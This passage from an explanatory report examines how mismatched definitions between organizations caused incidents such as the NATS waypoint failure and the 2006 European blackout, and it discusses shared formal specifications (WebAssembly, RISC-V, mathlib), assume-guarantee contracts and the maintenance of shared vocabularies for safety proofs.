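- The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth. The navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. If they had compared the two sets of figures, they would have seen a mismatch by a factor of about 4.45.
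- Within a week of first using the file, the navigators noticed that something was wrong. But they could directly measure only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that. They raised the problem by email and not through the project's formal reporting process.

### Two waypoints called DVL

On 28 August 2023, automatic flight-plan processing failed at NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, because a town in France and a place in North Dakota have the same three-letter code. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed an independent panel to investigate and published the panel's findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

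An airline files its route as a list of waypoints and air routes. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a European format and adds waypoints that the airline left out. NATS's software then has to find the part of the route that lies in UK airspace. That morning it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. The software identified APSOV as the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
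2. It looked for an exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, and the software accepted only exit points that were also in the airline's original plan, so it moved on.
3. It rejected the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

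In the resulting route, the flight left the UK long before it arrived. The software was designed to treat this as a critical error and disconnect itself, so that no corrupt data would reach the controllers. The backup system ran the same software and received the same plan, so it disconnected too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The danger of duplicate codes was known, and the panel reports an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code. NATS's design document included a rule that would have made the software ignore a duplicate that came before UK airspace, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left it out by mistake when writing the code. In its own investigation, NATS adds that nobody had fully turned the steps in its route-translation guide into formal requirements. The tests concentrated on the overall output, using large volumes of historic and simulated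 flight plans.

Such tests are poor at finding rare combinations of conditions. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold for this failure, and the system had processed more than 15 million plans without all six occurring together. If one in 15 million is a fair guess at the frequency, a test on a million historic plans would have had about a 6% chance of including such a case.

In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of the software had another safeguard, a test that would have detected that the route was nonsensical. The software would then have passed the plan to staff and kept running. The supplier's 2021 rewrite did not include this test, and NATS could not notice its absence because it had not known the test existed.

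A mismatch between two of NATS's own systems then prolonged the failure. The message switch that delivers flight plans keeps each one in its queue until the processor confirms that it has finished. The processor had disconnected without confirming. Both systems were behaving as designed, but whenever engineers reconnected them, the switch sent the same plan and the processor disconnected again. NATS's engineers knew both systems well, but the supplier's engineers understood the connection between them better. NATS waited more than four hours to call the supplier's engineers, who estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes of being called.

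### Two trip settings on one power line

On the evening of 4 November 2006, more than 15 million European households lost power. UCTE's *Final Report*, from the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes how the blackout began on a line between two German companies, E.ON Netz and RWE. Each company had a protective device at its end, which would disconnect the line if the current rose too high. The settings were different:

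| | E.ON Netz's end | RWE's end |
|---|---|---|
| Steady capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Highest current accepted | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Device disconnects the line at | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Either device could disconnect the line, so its real limit was 2,100 A. A current that E.ON's rules allowed for an hour would have tripped RWE's device. E.ON told the investigators that its dispatchers had not known RWE's setting. RWE replied that the two companies had exchanged their settings, most recently in September 2003. Both accounts may be true if the figures reached E.ON but not the people in its control room. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had already criticized E.ON for giving the difference in settings no specific attention.

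E.ON had agreed to switch off another line that evening while a shipyard moved a new ship down the river Ems. Switching it off increased the load on the line to RWE. At 21:41 RWE told E.ON that its safety limit was 1,795 A, and in a later call it also gave the protection settings. At 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON's dispatchers changed the connections inside a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 A. They had no time to calculate the effect, and later simulations show that the current rose by 67 A. Two seconds after the change, RWE's protection device disconnected the line. Other lines then became overloaded and disconnected, and 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three parts.

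A standard rule requires that the grid keep working after the loss of any single element. E.ON had judged from experience, without a calculation, that its grid would meet this rule. RWE ran the calculation just before E.ON switched off the other line, and found its own grid secure. But RWE's calculation left out failures inside E.ON's grid, which no UCTE rule required it to include. In the investigators' simulation, the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the line to RWE past 2,100 A. RWE's result was correct for the failures in its model, but the combined grid was unsafe.

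The split left western Europe about 9,000 MW short, but the operators had to cut off about 17,000 MW of demand. Much of the difference came from another mismatch. Wind turbines and small power plants on local networks usually had to stay connected only down to a frequency of 49.5 Hz, but the operators' emergency plans began to cut off customers near 49 Hz. As the frequency fell towards 49 Hz, many of these generators disconnected, which made the shortage worse by removing about 10,900 MW of generation. UCTE recommended that the operators revise their emergency plans to allow for such losses.

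### Where the bugs lie in verified software

None of these organizations had formally proved its software correct. A proof would probably have exposed the missing waypoint rule if someone had first made the rule a formal requirement. Studies of verified software give some idea of which errors would remain.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent with each other. By testing the systems and reading their code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

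In a post to a mailing list on system safety, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) quoted a paper's abstract, which blames bugs in these systems on violated assumptions. Faria (2017) replied under the same title that the quotation might mislead people, and added a passage that places the bugs in the specifications, in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk, and in the supporting tools. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

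The proofs were therefore valid, and the errors were in their assumptions. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may guarantee too much or too little, for example about whether a system carries out each request at most once. B's certificate has the same weakness, because the proof about badge holders is correct but the specification leaves out visitors.

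Later work mostly supports this picture. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports significant bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. Some of the conditions to be proved were at points the program could never reach, so the verifier accepted them without checking anything. A guarantee about a class with no members is empty in the same way. In another case, the verifier used a simplified stand-in for part of the program, and a fault in the stand-in hid an error in the specification.

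*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) found errors in both a specification and its program. Some safety violations existed only in the specification, while the program, already in use, had bugs that checking the specification could not reveal. The team made the most progress by recording what the program did and testing whether the specification allowed it. Companies A and B could do this with the warehouse logs. One recorded event that the model forbids would prove that the model is not a sound abstraction. A log without such events is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, since the rare event may not have happened yet.

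Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, but they studied only three systems, all with proofs checked by a computer. A handwritten proof can miss such bugs. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) notes that researchers found a safety bug in EPaxos, a well-known protocol, several years after its publication, even though its designers had supplied a formal specification and a handwritten proof.

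### Four kinds of mismatch

The incidents and studies contain three kinds of mismatch: the same name used for different things, different values for the same quantity, and an assumption that one side never stated. Mappings add a fourth, in which an error spreads through a chain of equivalences. The table gives a judgement of whether four common safeguards would catch each kind.

| Mismatch | Common upper ontology | Common domain vocabulary | Unit or identifier check | Run-time monitoring |
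|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name for two things (DVL) | No | Only if every identifier is unique | Yes | Yes, by stopping |
| Two values for one quantity (thruster units) | No | No, the two sides already had one | Yes, if it tests the number as well as the label | Yes, if someone follows up the warning |
| Two values for one quantity (trip settings) | No | Partly | No, both values were in amperes | Yes, but very late |
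| Unstated assumption (small generators) | No | No | No | Only after someone has stated it |
| Error in a chain of equivalences | Sometimes | It reduces the number of links | Rarely | Rarely |

An upper ontology would not have prevented any of the three incidents, because upper ontologies detect confusion between very different categories, and the people in these cases confused things of the same kind. Deauville and Devil's Lake are both places, and a force is the same kind of quantity whether it is measured in pounds or newtons.

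A common vocabulary would have been of limited help, because the organizations already had most of one. The orbiter's teams had a written specification with the right unit. The airline, Eurocontrol and NATS all used the same waypoint codes, and by RWE's account the two grid companies had exchanged their settings. They lacked a way to make sure that software and staff used what the organizations had agreed. For the power line, a vocabulary could still have helped by treating the trip setting as a property of each device. Software could then have compared the two values and given the dispatchers the lower one.

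A unit check that only compares labels would have accepted the thruster file if the software had mislabeled each number as "newton-seconds". A better check tracks units through the whole calculation, or runs a simulated firing of known size through both teams' software and compares the results. Identifier checks are easier. NATS's software could have compared the coordinates of the two DVLs as well as their names.

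Unstated assumptions are the hardest to catch, because no program can compare a statement with one that nobody wrote down. The obvious remedy is an interface contract, in which each side records what it assumes and guarantees. A monitor can then check for violations of the recorded assumptions. For example, B's engineers could write "everyone in the aisles wears a badge", and A could count the exceptions.

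Chains of equivalences are a risk for any plan that connects many organizations through mappings. If a = b and b = c, then a = c, so a reasoner can combine links that nobody has looked at together. Suppose 50 names correctly refer to one thing and another 50 to a different thing. A single wrong link between the two groups makes every name in one equivalent to every name in the other, which adds 2,500 false equivalences. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If 95% of links are correct and errors are independent, a chain of ten links has only about a 60% chance of being entirely correct.

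Each link can look reasonable to the people who made it. Suppose A and B have accepted the earlier match, Person = BadgeHolder. B and the building's security firm then agree that BadgeHolder = AccessCard, because each badge holder has exactly one card. A's software may count cards when it needs to count people. It would treat a card left in a drawer as a person who never moves, and it would miss a visitor without a card. BFO alone would not rule this out, because it classifies both people and cards as objects. An axiom that nothing is both a person and a piece of equipment would expose the error.

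One-way links between models lead to fewer false inferences than equivalence links. If BadgeHolder and Visitor are each declared equivalent to Person, it follows that they are equivalent to each other, but this doesn't follow if each is only declared narrower than Person. Engineers should therefore claim equivalence only where they need it and can defend it.

### What stopping costs

Of the systems in these incidents, NATS's came closest to switching to a trustworthy backup, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. It stopped before it could send false data to a controller, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure that day. But automatic processing was down for almost six hours, and staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. The CAA's panel puts the total cost at roughly £75m to £100m, and the CAA estimates that the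 failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The backup didn't help because it was identical to the main system, so it protected against broken hardware but not against a flaw in the shared software or model. The panel also thought that the software should have set the one bad plan aside and continued. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether the fault lay in one plan or in many, and that stopping was the safest response. This is a fair defence of stopping, but it only weakly justifies sending the same plan to an identical backup.

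RWE's device protected the power line by shutting it off, but this overloaded other parts of the grid, so a state that was safe for the line was unsafe for the grid as a whole. Automatic cuts to customers' supply prevented a Europe-wide blackout, and the operators restored normal conditions in less than two hours. Mars Climate Orbiter could not stop. Shortly before the spacecraft arrived, its operators discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but they had not prepared the procedure and never carried it out.

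The warehouse is an easier case, because a vehicle that stands still is usually safe. If visitors without badges are present 2% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and all of B's vehicles stop whenever one is there, B loses about 175 hours of work a year. B might well accept that loss, though its vehicles would need new sensors to recognize visitors. B's engineers would also have to specify where vehicles may stop, so that none blocks a fire exit.

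## Sharing only narrow definitions and interface contracts

Companies A and B could agree only on exact definitions of the few things they both use, such as the radio message a badge sends, and on what each company's vehicles may do to the other's. They may then not need to share a world model, or even to translate between their own. Programmers, chip designers and mathematicians already share narrow formal definitions like these, in some cases with direct competitors.

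### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that web browsers run alongside JavaScript. Programmers write in a language such as C++ or Rust, and a compiler translates their code into Wasm. Competing browsers have to run the same program in the same way, because a website's developers can't choose which browser a visitor uses. According to *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018), Wasm's working group included people from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, all of which had committed to supporting the language fully.

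The official standard defines Wasm in mathematical rules as well as in English. For an arithmetic instruction, the rules are roughly:

c₁, c₂, op → c, if c is a possible result of op(c₁, c₂)

c₁, c₂, op → trap, if op(c₁, c₂) has no result

A *trap* is an error that ends the program. Integer division by zero has no result, so every browser has to end the program there, and confusion like that over the warehouse's fire rule could not arise.

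Watt translated the definition into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, which took about 700 lines, and tried to prove two properties that the designers had claimed for programs that pass Wasm's type check. Such a program should keep its types as it runs, and it should never reach a state that no rule covers. The attempt exposed several errors, some of which made the claims false:

- A trap should pass up through all the surrounding code and end the program, but under the draft rules it could get stuck on the way. Watt sent the designers a counterexample and a correction, which they adopted.
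- A "return" instruction outside any function passed the type check, although the designers had meant to forbid it. Finding the right correction took longer, and Watt modelled several candidates before the group settled on one.
- Wasm programs can call functions that the browser supplies. These may do almost anything, but the standard required them to leave certain facts true. The requirements were too weak, so a function could meet them all and still crash a correct program. The designers rewrote that part of the standard.

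The error about browser functions is the most relevant to world models because it occurred at the boundary between Wasm and outside software. Wasm's designers do not define that software and can only write down their assumptions about it.

For each new WebAssembly (Wasm) feature, designers used to write the formal rules, an English version, a reference implementation and a set of tests by hand. *Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner, Lindley and colleagues, 2023) blames this work for much of the delay to threads, an eagerly awaited feature. The SpecTec tool lets designers write the rules once and generates most of the rest, including a program that runs Wasm directly from its definition. That program passed all 23,778 official tests that applied to it. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports ten errors in five proposals that were otherwise ready for the next version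 of the standard.

The Wasm community voted to adopt SpecTec in March 2025. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) reports that the developers had found numerous bugs in the handwritten English text. But people still wrote the sections on basic arithmetic by hand, and the soundness proof based on SpecTec's output covered only version 1.0 features. Formal agreement can also take much longer than technical agreement. The groups finished version 2.0 in early 2022, but it became official only in December 2024 (Rossberg, 2025, *Wasm 2.0 Completed*).

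Version 3.0, the first that its editors produced with SpecTec, adds "relaxed" versions of *vector instructions*, which operate on several numbers at once (Rossberg, 2025). Processors differ in how they handle some edge cases of these instructions, and forcing them all to give the same answer slows them down. Each implementation may therefore choose a relaxed instruction's result from a fixed set. A proof that covers every result in the set holds on every conforming machine. Users who need identical results everywhere, such as blockchain operators, can choose a stricter profile with one prescribed result.

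### RISC-V and real chips

An *instruction set* defines the instructions a processor understands and what each one does. Programs and chips usually come from different companies, and both rely on this definition. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) describes how awkward it used to be to prove anything about real processors, because their instruction sets were very complex, protected by patents or not openly specified. Researchers invented their own instead. RISC-V is a newer, simpler instruction set, and the nonprofit behind it lets anyone build a chip that uses it.

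RISC-V International maintains an official formal model, which *SafeJIT* (2026) calls the golden reference for the instruction set. The model is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Tools can turn a Sail model into definitions for several proof assistants, or into an emulator that runs programs for testing, as *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) explains.

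A shared definition lets one team prove that its compiler produces correct instructions and another prove that its processor carries them out. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes a small embedded system in which researchers joined two such proofs. Instead of the official model of RISC-V, they used a formal definition that a group at MIT had written in the programming language Haskell. More than one definition is therefore in use, even though the official model is available to anyone.

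*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) shows what happens when a model of this kind meets a physical chip. With the help of AI agents, the researchers verified xv6, a small operating system, against the Sail model. During the project they updated the model three times, once to correct a bug in how it handled memory tables. They then ran tests on a real chip, the JH7110, and found several differences:

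- The chip follows an earlier revision of RISC-V and lacks some registers that xv6 uses.
- If a program changes its own instructions, the chip keeps running the old ones until it reaches a special instruction that clears them. The researchers extended their model to allow this.
- The Sail model prescribes one particular design for a small cache of memory addresses. QEMU, a widely used emulator, behaves differently. The researchers would prefer a model that allows a range of designs.

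The cache is the most worrying case for a safety proof. The model allows only one cache design, so it is not a sound abstraction of machines with other designs, and a proof about the model may not hold for them.

The x86-64 instruction set, which most desktop computers use, shows how much harder it is to write a definition after the processors already exist. *sail-x86* (2026) built a Sail model from Intel's documentation, largely with the help of language models, compared it with real processors, and used it to start unmodified copies of Linux and Windows 95. This uncovered an error in Intel's manual and a case where Linux relies on behaviour that the manual leaves undefined. Linux is wrong on a strict reading of the manual, but a model that ignored how Linux and the processors actually behave would be of little use, so writing the definition was partly empirical work.

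### The mathematical library mathlib

Mathlib is a mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean. Its users share definitions, such as what a group or a continuous function is, and build their proofs on them. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports 140,000 lines of code and 11 maintainers, while *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.9 million lines and about 30 maintainers. Most users are mathematicians, but engineers have also used it to verify privacy software.

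Lean checks every proof in the library, but people have to check that each definition captures what mathematicians mean. Anyone may comment on a proposed change, and a maintainer has to approve it. In the year before the report by Baanen and colleagues, about a third of the changes that maintainers accepted already had an experienced reviewer's endorsement. About 1,500 proposals were open at the time.

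Automatic checks called *linters* catch common mistakes. One prototype warns users who subtract natural numbers without first showing that the result can't be negative. It would catch the error in the earlier stopping-distance rule, where Lean would treat any negative gap as zero.

Disagreements about definitions in mathlib are mostly about convenience. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn and Ebner, 2020) points out that logical coherence is only one of the properties people want from such a library. For example, mathlib used to have combined definitions for structures with both an ordering and an operation such as addition. The growing number of combinations slowed Lean's searches, so a contributor split them into separate parts, and the whole library compiled 6% faster. Both versions describe the same mathematical objects, so users had to rewrite code but didn't have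 to give up any theorem.

### Subjects that people designed

These definitions work well largely because people designed what they define. If a browser runs a program differently from the Wasm standard, its makers correct the browser, but if a pedestrian walks faster than A's world model allows, A has to correct the model. Wasm's designers could also change the language when a rule proved awkward, an option that people modeling pedestrians don't have.

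Design alone isn't enough, though. *P4-SpecTec* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the definitions of P4, a language for programming network equipment, diverged. The official specification was 190 pages of informal English, while the main compiler had grown to 300,000 lines of code. Version 1.2.2 introduced a new kind of type in May 2021, but the compiler mishandled some cases until March 2025. Researchers had written formal definitions, but these stayed close to version 1.2.2 as the language changed.

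Lee and colleagues wrote an executable definition of the latest version of P4 and found 24 bugs in the specification and the compiler. P4's design group has adopted their tool on conditions that include documentation and a transition period. Wasm avoided most of this trouble because its formal rules were part of the standard from the start, and because browser makers lose users if websites don't work.

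People design the warehouse's badge messages, speed limits, marked zones and right-of-way rules at crossings, so Companies A and B could share exact definitions of them. The companies can't settle by agreement how people walk, but the owner can sometimes design the building to make an assumption about people more reliable. For example, if turnstiles open only for badges, "everyone in the aisles wears a badge" is much closer to a rule of the building than a guess about its visitors.

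### What an interface contract contains

For everything else, the companies can keep their own models and agree only on how their systems affect each other. An *interface contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The component meets the contract if its guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so the contract doesn't restrict what the component does when the assumption fails.

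Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a precise version for a machine that moves from state to state. The engineer chooses a condition, Safe, on the machine's internal states and proves two things:

Safe(state) and Assumed(input) → Safe(next state)

Safe(state) → Guaranteed(output)

If the machine starts in a safe state and every input meets the assumption, the first line ensures that the machine stays in safe states, and the second ensures that every output meets the guarantee.

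The contract consists only of Assumed and Guaranteed, which describe inputs and outputs. The states and the condition Safe belong to the company's own model, and no other company has to translate them. People also have less to read. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce longer proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully.

### One vehicle behind another

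Suppose one of A's vehicles follows one of B's down an aisle. The two companies agree on these contracts:

| Vehicle | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| B's, in front | The floor is level | It never slows by more than 2 metres per second squared |
| A's, behind | The floor is level, and the vehicle in front never slows by more than 2 metres per second squared | It never touches the vehicle in front |

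B proves its guarantee in its own model, which includes tyre wear and the weight of the load. A's model has neither, but it includes the half-second delay before A's vehicle reacts. Both vehicles travel at 2 metres per second, and A's vehicle keeps a gap of 1.2 metres at that speed.

B's vehicle travels at least 1 metre during an emergency stop. A's vehicle travels 1 metre before it reacts and another metre while braking at 2 metres per second squared. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 1 metre, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare.

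To combine the contracts, someone has to state what the pair of vehicles assumes and guarantees as a whole. Here the pair assumes a level floor and guarantees that the vehicles never collide from behind. Capucci and Myers's rule for joining components then requires two checks:

1. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole. A's guarantee is enough for this.
2. The components' guarantees and the assumption of the whole together imply each component's assumption. The level floor meets B's assumption. The level floor and B's guarantee together meet A's.

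Neither check involves tyres, loads or reaction times, so it doesn't matter that A's model has no variable for tyre wear. The companies only need to agree on how quickly B's vehicle may slow down.

### Replacing a component

A company will sometimes want to change its vehicle without asking everyone else to redo their proofs. It can do so if the new contract *refines* the old one, which means:

old assumption → new assumption

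old assumption and new guarantee → old guarantee

The new vehicle has to work wherever the old one did, with a guarantee at least as strong. For example, B could replace its vehicle with one that also meets the same guarantee on sloping floors, and A's proof would still hold.

The rule can have surprising results. If B fits better brakes that slow its vehicle at 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops in 0.5 metres, while A's still needs 2 metres. The gap shrinks by 1.5 metres, so A's vehicle hits B's. The better brakes make B's vehicle safer for a pedestrian in front of it but more dangerous for the vehicle behind. B could limit the brakes in software, or the companies could agree on a new contract under which A widens its gap to 1.6 metres.

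Capucci and Myers also prove that a contract can carry over from a simple model to a detailed one, as with sound abstractions. If B proves the contract for the simple model, and the detailed model simulates the simple one in the right way, the contract also holds for the detailed model.

### Circular assumptions

Contracts are harder to combine when each component relies on the other. Suppose company A promises that its vehicle will stay under 2 metres per second as long as company B's does, and B makes the same promise in return. Both vehicles could still exceed the limit at the same instant without either company breaking its promise, because each promise applies only while the other vehicle stays under the limit.

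The companies can prevent this with a delay. Each promises that its vehicle will stay under the limit at every step, provided the other vehicle stayed under it at all *earlier* steps. If a vehicle ever exceeded the limit, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both vehicles would have stayed under the limit at all earlier steps, so both promises would still apply at that step, and neither vehicle could have exceeded the limit.

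The two conditions from Capucci and Myers have this delay built in, because a machine's output depends on its current state, and an input can affect only the next state. The machines also have to start in safe states. Engineers who model a controller that reacts to another within the same step need a different argument.

A delay doesn't help with promises that something will *eventually* happen. Suppose two vehicles meet at a crossing, and each company promises that its vehicle will eventually cross if the other one does. Both vehicles can then wait forever without either company breaking its promise. The previous argument doesn't apply here because there is no first moment at which anything goes wrong. At least one company has to make a promise that doesn't depend on the other, such as crossing within ten seconds whenever its vehicle has priority. Capucci and Myers's rules for safe states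 don't cover promises of this kind, though they plan to extend the rules.

### Composing proofs of stability

Some safety guarantees require a quantity, such as the frequency of a power grid or the spacing of vehicles in a line, to settle after a disturbance. Engineers often prove that it will with a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state a number, a little like its energy. The number is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If it always falls over time, the system settles. Engineers can use the system's equations to check that the number always falls, without solving them.

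Systems that other systems disturb need a weaker condition called *input-to-state stability*: a small disturbance causes only a small deviation, which dies away when the disturbance stops. If φ is the Lyapunov function, it is enough to show that:

rate of change of φ ≤ α(disturbance) − κ(φ)

Both α and κ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. When φ is large compared with the disturbance, the right-hand side is negative, so φ falls.

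Capucci and Myers treat this inequality as a contract that uses numbers instead of true-or-false statements. The assumption measures the size of the disturbance, and the guarantee limits the size of the output. When engineers connect two components, the output of the first disturbs the second, so part of the first component's tendency to settle has to offset that disturbance. Capucci and Myers call the allowance for this *slack*, and the proof carries over to the connected system only if there is enough of it.

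A simple case shows why. Let e₁ and e₂ measure how far two controllers are from their targets, and let k measure how strongly each disturbs the other:

rate of change of e₁ ≤ k × e₂ − e₁

rate of change of e₂ ≤ k × e₁ − e₂

Adding the two lines gives:

rate of change of (e₁ + e₂) ≤ −(1 − k) × (e₁ + e₂)

If k is 0.5, the total deviation shrinks towards zero. If k is 1.5, the right-hand side is positive, so the proof fails and the total can grow without limit. In both cases, each controller would settle if it ran alone. Two companies could therefore each have a valid proof of stability and still build an unstable system together, unless they also compare how strongly their controllers affect each other.

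A failed check doesn't prove that the system is unstable, because a different choice of Lyapunov functions might succeed. The work is also still theoretical. ARIA funded both researchers, but their paper is about the algebra of contracts and leaves practical tools to future work.

### Contracts for physical systems

Contracts suit physical systems that affect each other through a few measurable quantities. The 2006 European blackout began on a line between two companies that had set different limits on its current, and a contract for that line would have let software compare the two limits. European grid operators exchange models of their networks in a common format, CGMES, with agreed data for the points where the networks meet. The format makes such comparisons easier, but the operators still have to make them and keep the data correct.

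The IEEE 2846 standard lists the assumptions that safety models of automated vehicles should make about other road users, which makes it harder to forget one. But two companies can both include a maximum walking speed and choose different values. In the earlier braking example, whether the proof succeeded depended on whether that speed was 1 or 2 metres per second. A contract therefore has to include the values as well as the list of assumptions.

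Physical assumptions can also fail while the system is running, and a contract with true-or-false statements then guarantees nothing. If the aisle slopes by even one degree, A's guarantee lapses, although the vehicle would probably still stop in time. Engineers can add a second contract for that case, for example one that requires a wider gap on sloping floors, and a sensor that detects the slope. Stability contracts fail more gradually, because a somewhat larger disturbance causes a somewhat larger deviation.

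### Meanings at the boundary

Contracts reduce, but don't eliminate, the terms that companies have to share. The contracts for the two vehicles depend on what "slows by more than 2 metres per second squared" means. Suppose B's engineers average the slowing over a full second, while A's engineers mean the value at every instant. B then fits the brakes that slow the vehicle at 4 metres per second squared. The vehicle stops from 2 metres per second in half a second, so its average over the full second is exactly 2 metres per second squared. B's guarantee is true under B's definition, but A's vehicle still hits B's. A unit check would miss the difference in definitions because the units and numbers match.

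Sharing fewer terms at least gives engineers a better chance of finding such differences. At the precision of the best anatomy matcher, the chance that all correspondences are correct is about 86% for three and 37% for 20. Two engineers can also go through three definitions in an afternoon.

A contract can also leave out an assumption nobody thought of, such as that everyone in the aisles wears a badge, and then it has the same gap as B's certificate.

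### Harms that arise only from the whole

Some harms arise even if both companies keep their contracts. Suppose the warehouse has a fire exit 2 metres wide, and each company guarantees that its parked vehicles leave at least 1 metre of it clear. One of A's vehicles blocks 0.9 metres on the left, and one of B's blocks 0.9 metres on the right. Both guarantees hold, but the remaining gap of 0.2 metres is too narrow for people to escape through.

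Capucci and Myers's first check would catch this problem if someone had written a guarantee for the whole building, such as "at least 1 metre of the exit is always clear", because the two companies' guarantees don't imply it. But neither company has a reason to write one, since each is responsible only for its own vehicles.

Risk limits have the same problem. If two companies each guarantee at most 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour for their own vehicles, the warehouse could have up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ for the whole warehouse, someone has to divide it between the companies, for example by giving each half.

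The exit and the risk limit are easy to handle once someone has thought of them. Other harms depend on how people respond to both companies' vehicles. If all the vehicles give way to each other and to pedestrians, a busy aisle may jam, and staff may start cutting through the loading dock, where lorries are reversing. No contract between A and B covers the dock. Foreseeing this harm requires a model of the whole building, including the people in it, though it can be much less detailed than either company's model of its own vehicles.

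## Maintaining a shared model and trusting outside certificates

Buildings, vehicles and working habits change, so companies A and B will have to revise any definition they share. Each revision can affect proofs that other people already rely on.

### One changed definition

Suppose the warehouse's owner maintains a small vocabulary that both companies use. Version 1 defines a person as a human on foot (the arrow means "exactly when"):

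Person(x) ↔ Human(x) and OnFoot(x)

Staff then start riding kick scooters between the aisles. To protect the riders, the owner drops the second condition in version 2:

Person(x) ↔ Human(x)

A has a certificate that its vehicles never strike a Person. As in the earlier braking example, they need one second and one metre to stop, and they brake when a person comes within 3.5 metres. The proof uses this axiom:

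Person(x) → x moves at no more than 2 metres per second

Person and vehicle therefore cover at most 3 metres between them before the vehicle stops.

After the change, A rechecks the old proof, and it still passes because it relies on the axiom and never uses the definition of Person. But the axiom now also covers scooter riders, who can reach 4 metres per second. A rider and a vehicle could cover 5 metres between them in that second, so A's vehicle could hit the rider even though A has a valid proof.

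A's engineers could have avoided this by writing the axiom only for the people whose speed they had measured:

Human(x) and OnFoot(x) → x moves at no more than 2 metres per second

Under version 1, every Person meets both conditions, so the proof works. Under version 2, a Person might not be on foot, so the checker rejects the proof. Engineers should therefore state each axiom in the narrowest terms that their evidence supports.

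The same change affects other items in different ways:

| Item | Effect of version 2 | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: no vehicle strikes a Person | Stricter, in the same words | The proof and every axiom about Person |
| Rule: a Person is always within 20 metres of the emergency stop | Weaker, because a rider now counts | Whether the rule still gives enough protection |
| Mapping: Person = Pedestrian in the fire plan | Wrong, because Pedestrian is now narrower | The mapping and every claim that uses it |
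| B's guarantee that its vehicle never slows by more than 2 metres per second squared | None | Nothing |

To find these items, engineers need a record of which definitions each one uses, directly or through other definitions. Software can then list everything that depends on Person and rerun the proofs. People still have to review the axioms, mappings and rules. A's old certificate is still correct for version 1, so it should name the exact version of every definition it uses.

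SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary, shows how far such a change can spread. *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications*, from SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, describes replacing "fetal head structure" in definitions with "head structure" plus a note that the finding occurs in the fetal period. The organization is reviewing all 106 terms under "Fetal part" and has told countries that maintain their own extensions to update those extensions so that terms are classified consistently.

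Staying on an old version postpones this work but creates other risks. SNOMED International (2017) said it was ending licences for older versions that April because the safety risk of using them was likely to grow. It had announced the decision in 2009, giving users about eight years to move.

### Storage that checks proofs

ARIA wants software to do much of this bookkeeping. The store that Ammann describes would keep models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so a program could look up which proofs use Person. Engineers and AI agents could copy a model, try a change and merge it back. The store would also keep abandoned attempts to record how the model developed. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violate, while ordinary version control shows only the conflicting lines of text.

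The store could also refuse a change submitted without a proof. Suppose the owner requires that A's no-strike theorem always hold, and A has written its axiom in the narrow form. The store would then reject version 2 until someone proved the theorem for riders too, perhaps after A had increased its braking distance to 5.5 metres. The store would recheck only what a change affects, which matters for large models because full checks can be slow. Rocq took 21 hours to check the library that Blanqui and Gontard translated.

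Ammann notes that a stored theorem is guaranteed to be true only if the checker and the axioms are correct. With A's original axiom, the store would have accepted version 2 without a warning.

Each agent would work on its own copy of the model, and its changes would reach the other copies later. This would let many agents work at once, but A and B could hold different versions of Person for a while. They would need a rule about which version their vehicles must follow in the meantime.

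The store is still mostly a plan. ARIA has asked its theory teams to define data structures that support version control for world models, specifications and certificates. HASH, a software company that leads the programme's research on human-AI interaction, already has data tools, including a database that tracks where each piece of information came from. In May 2026 the company wrote that these tools closely match ARIA's aims for storage.

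### SNOMED CT and ICD-11

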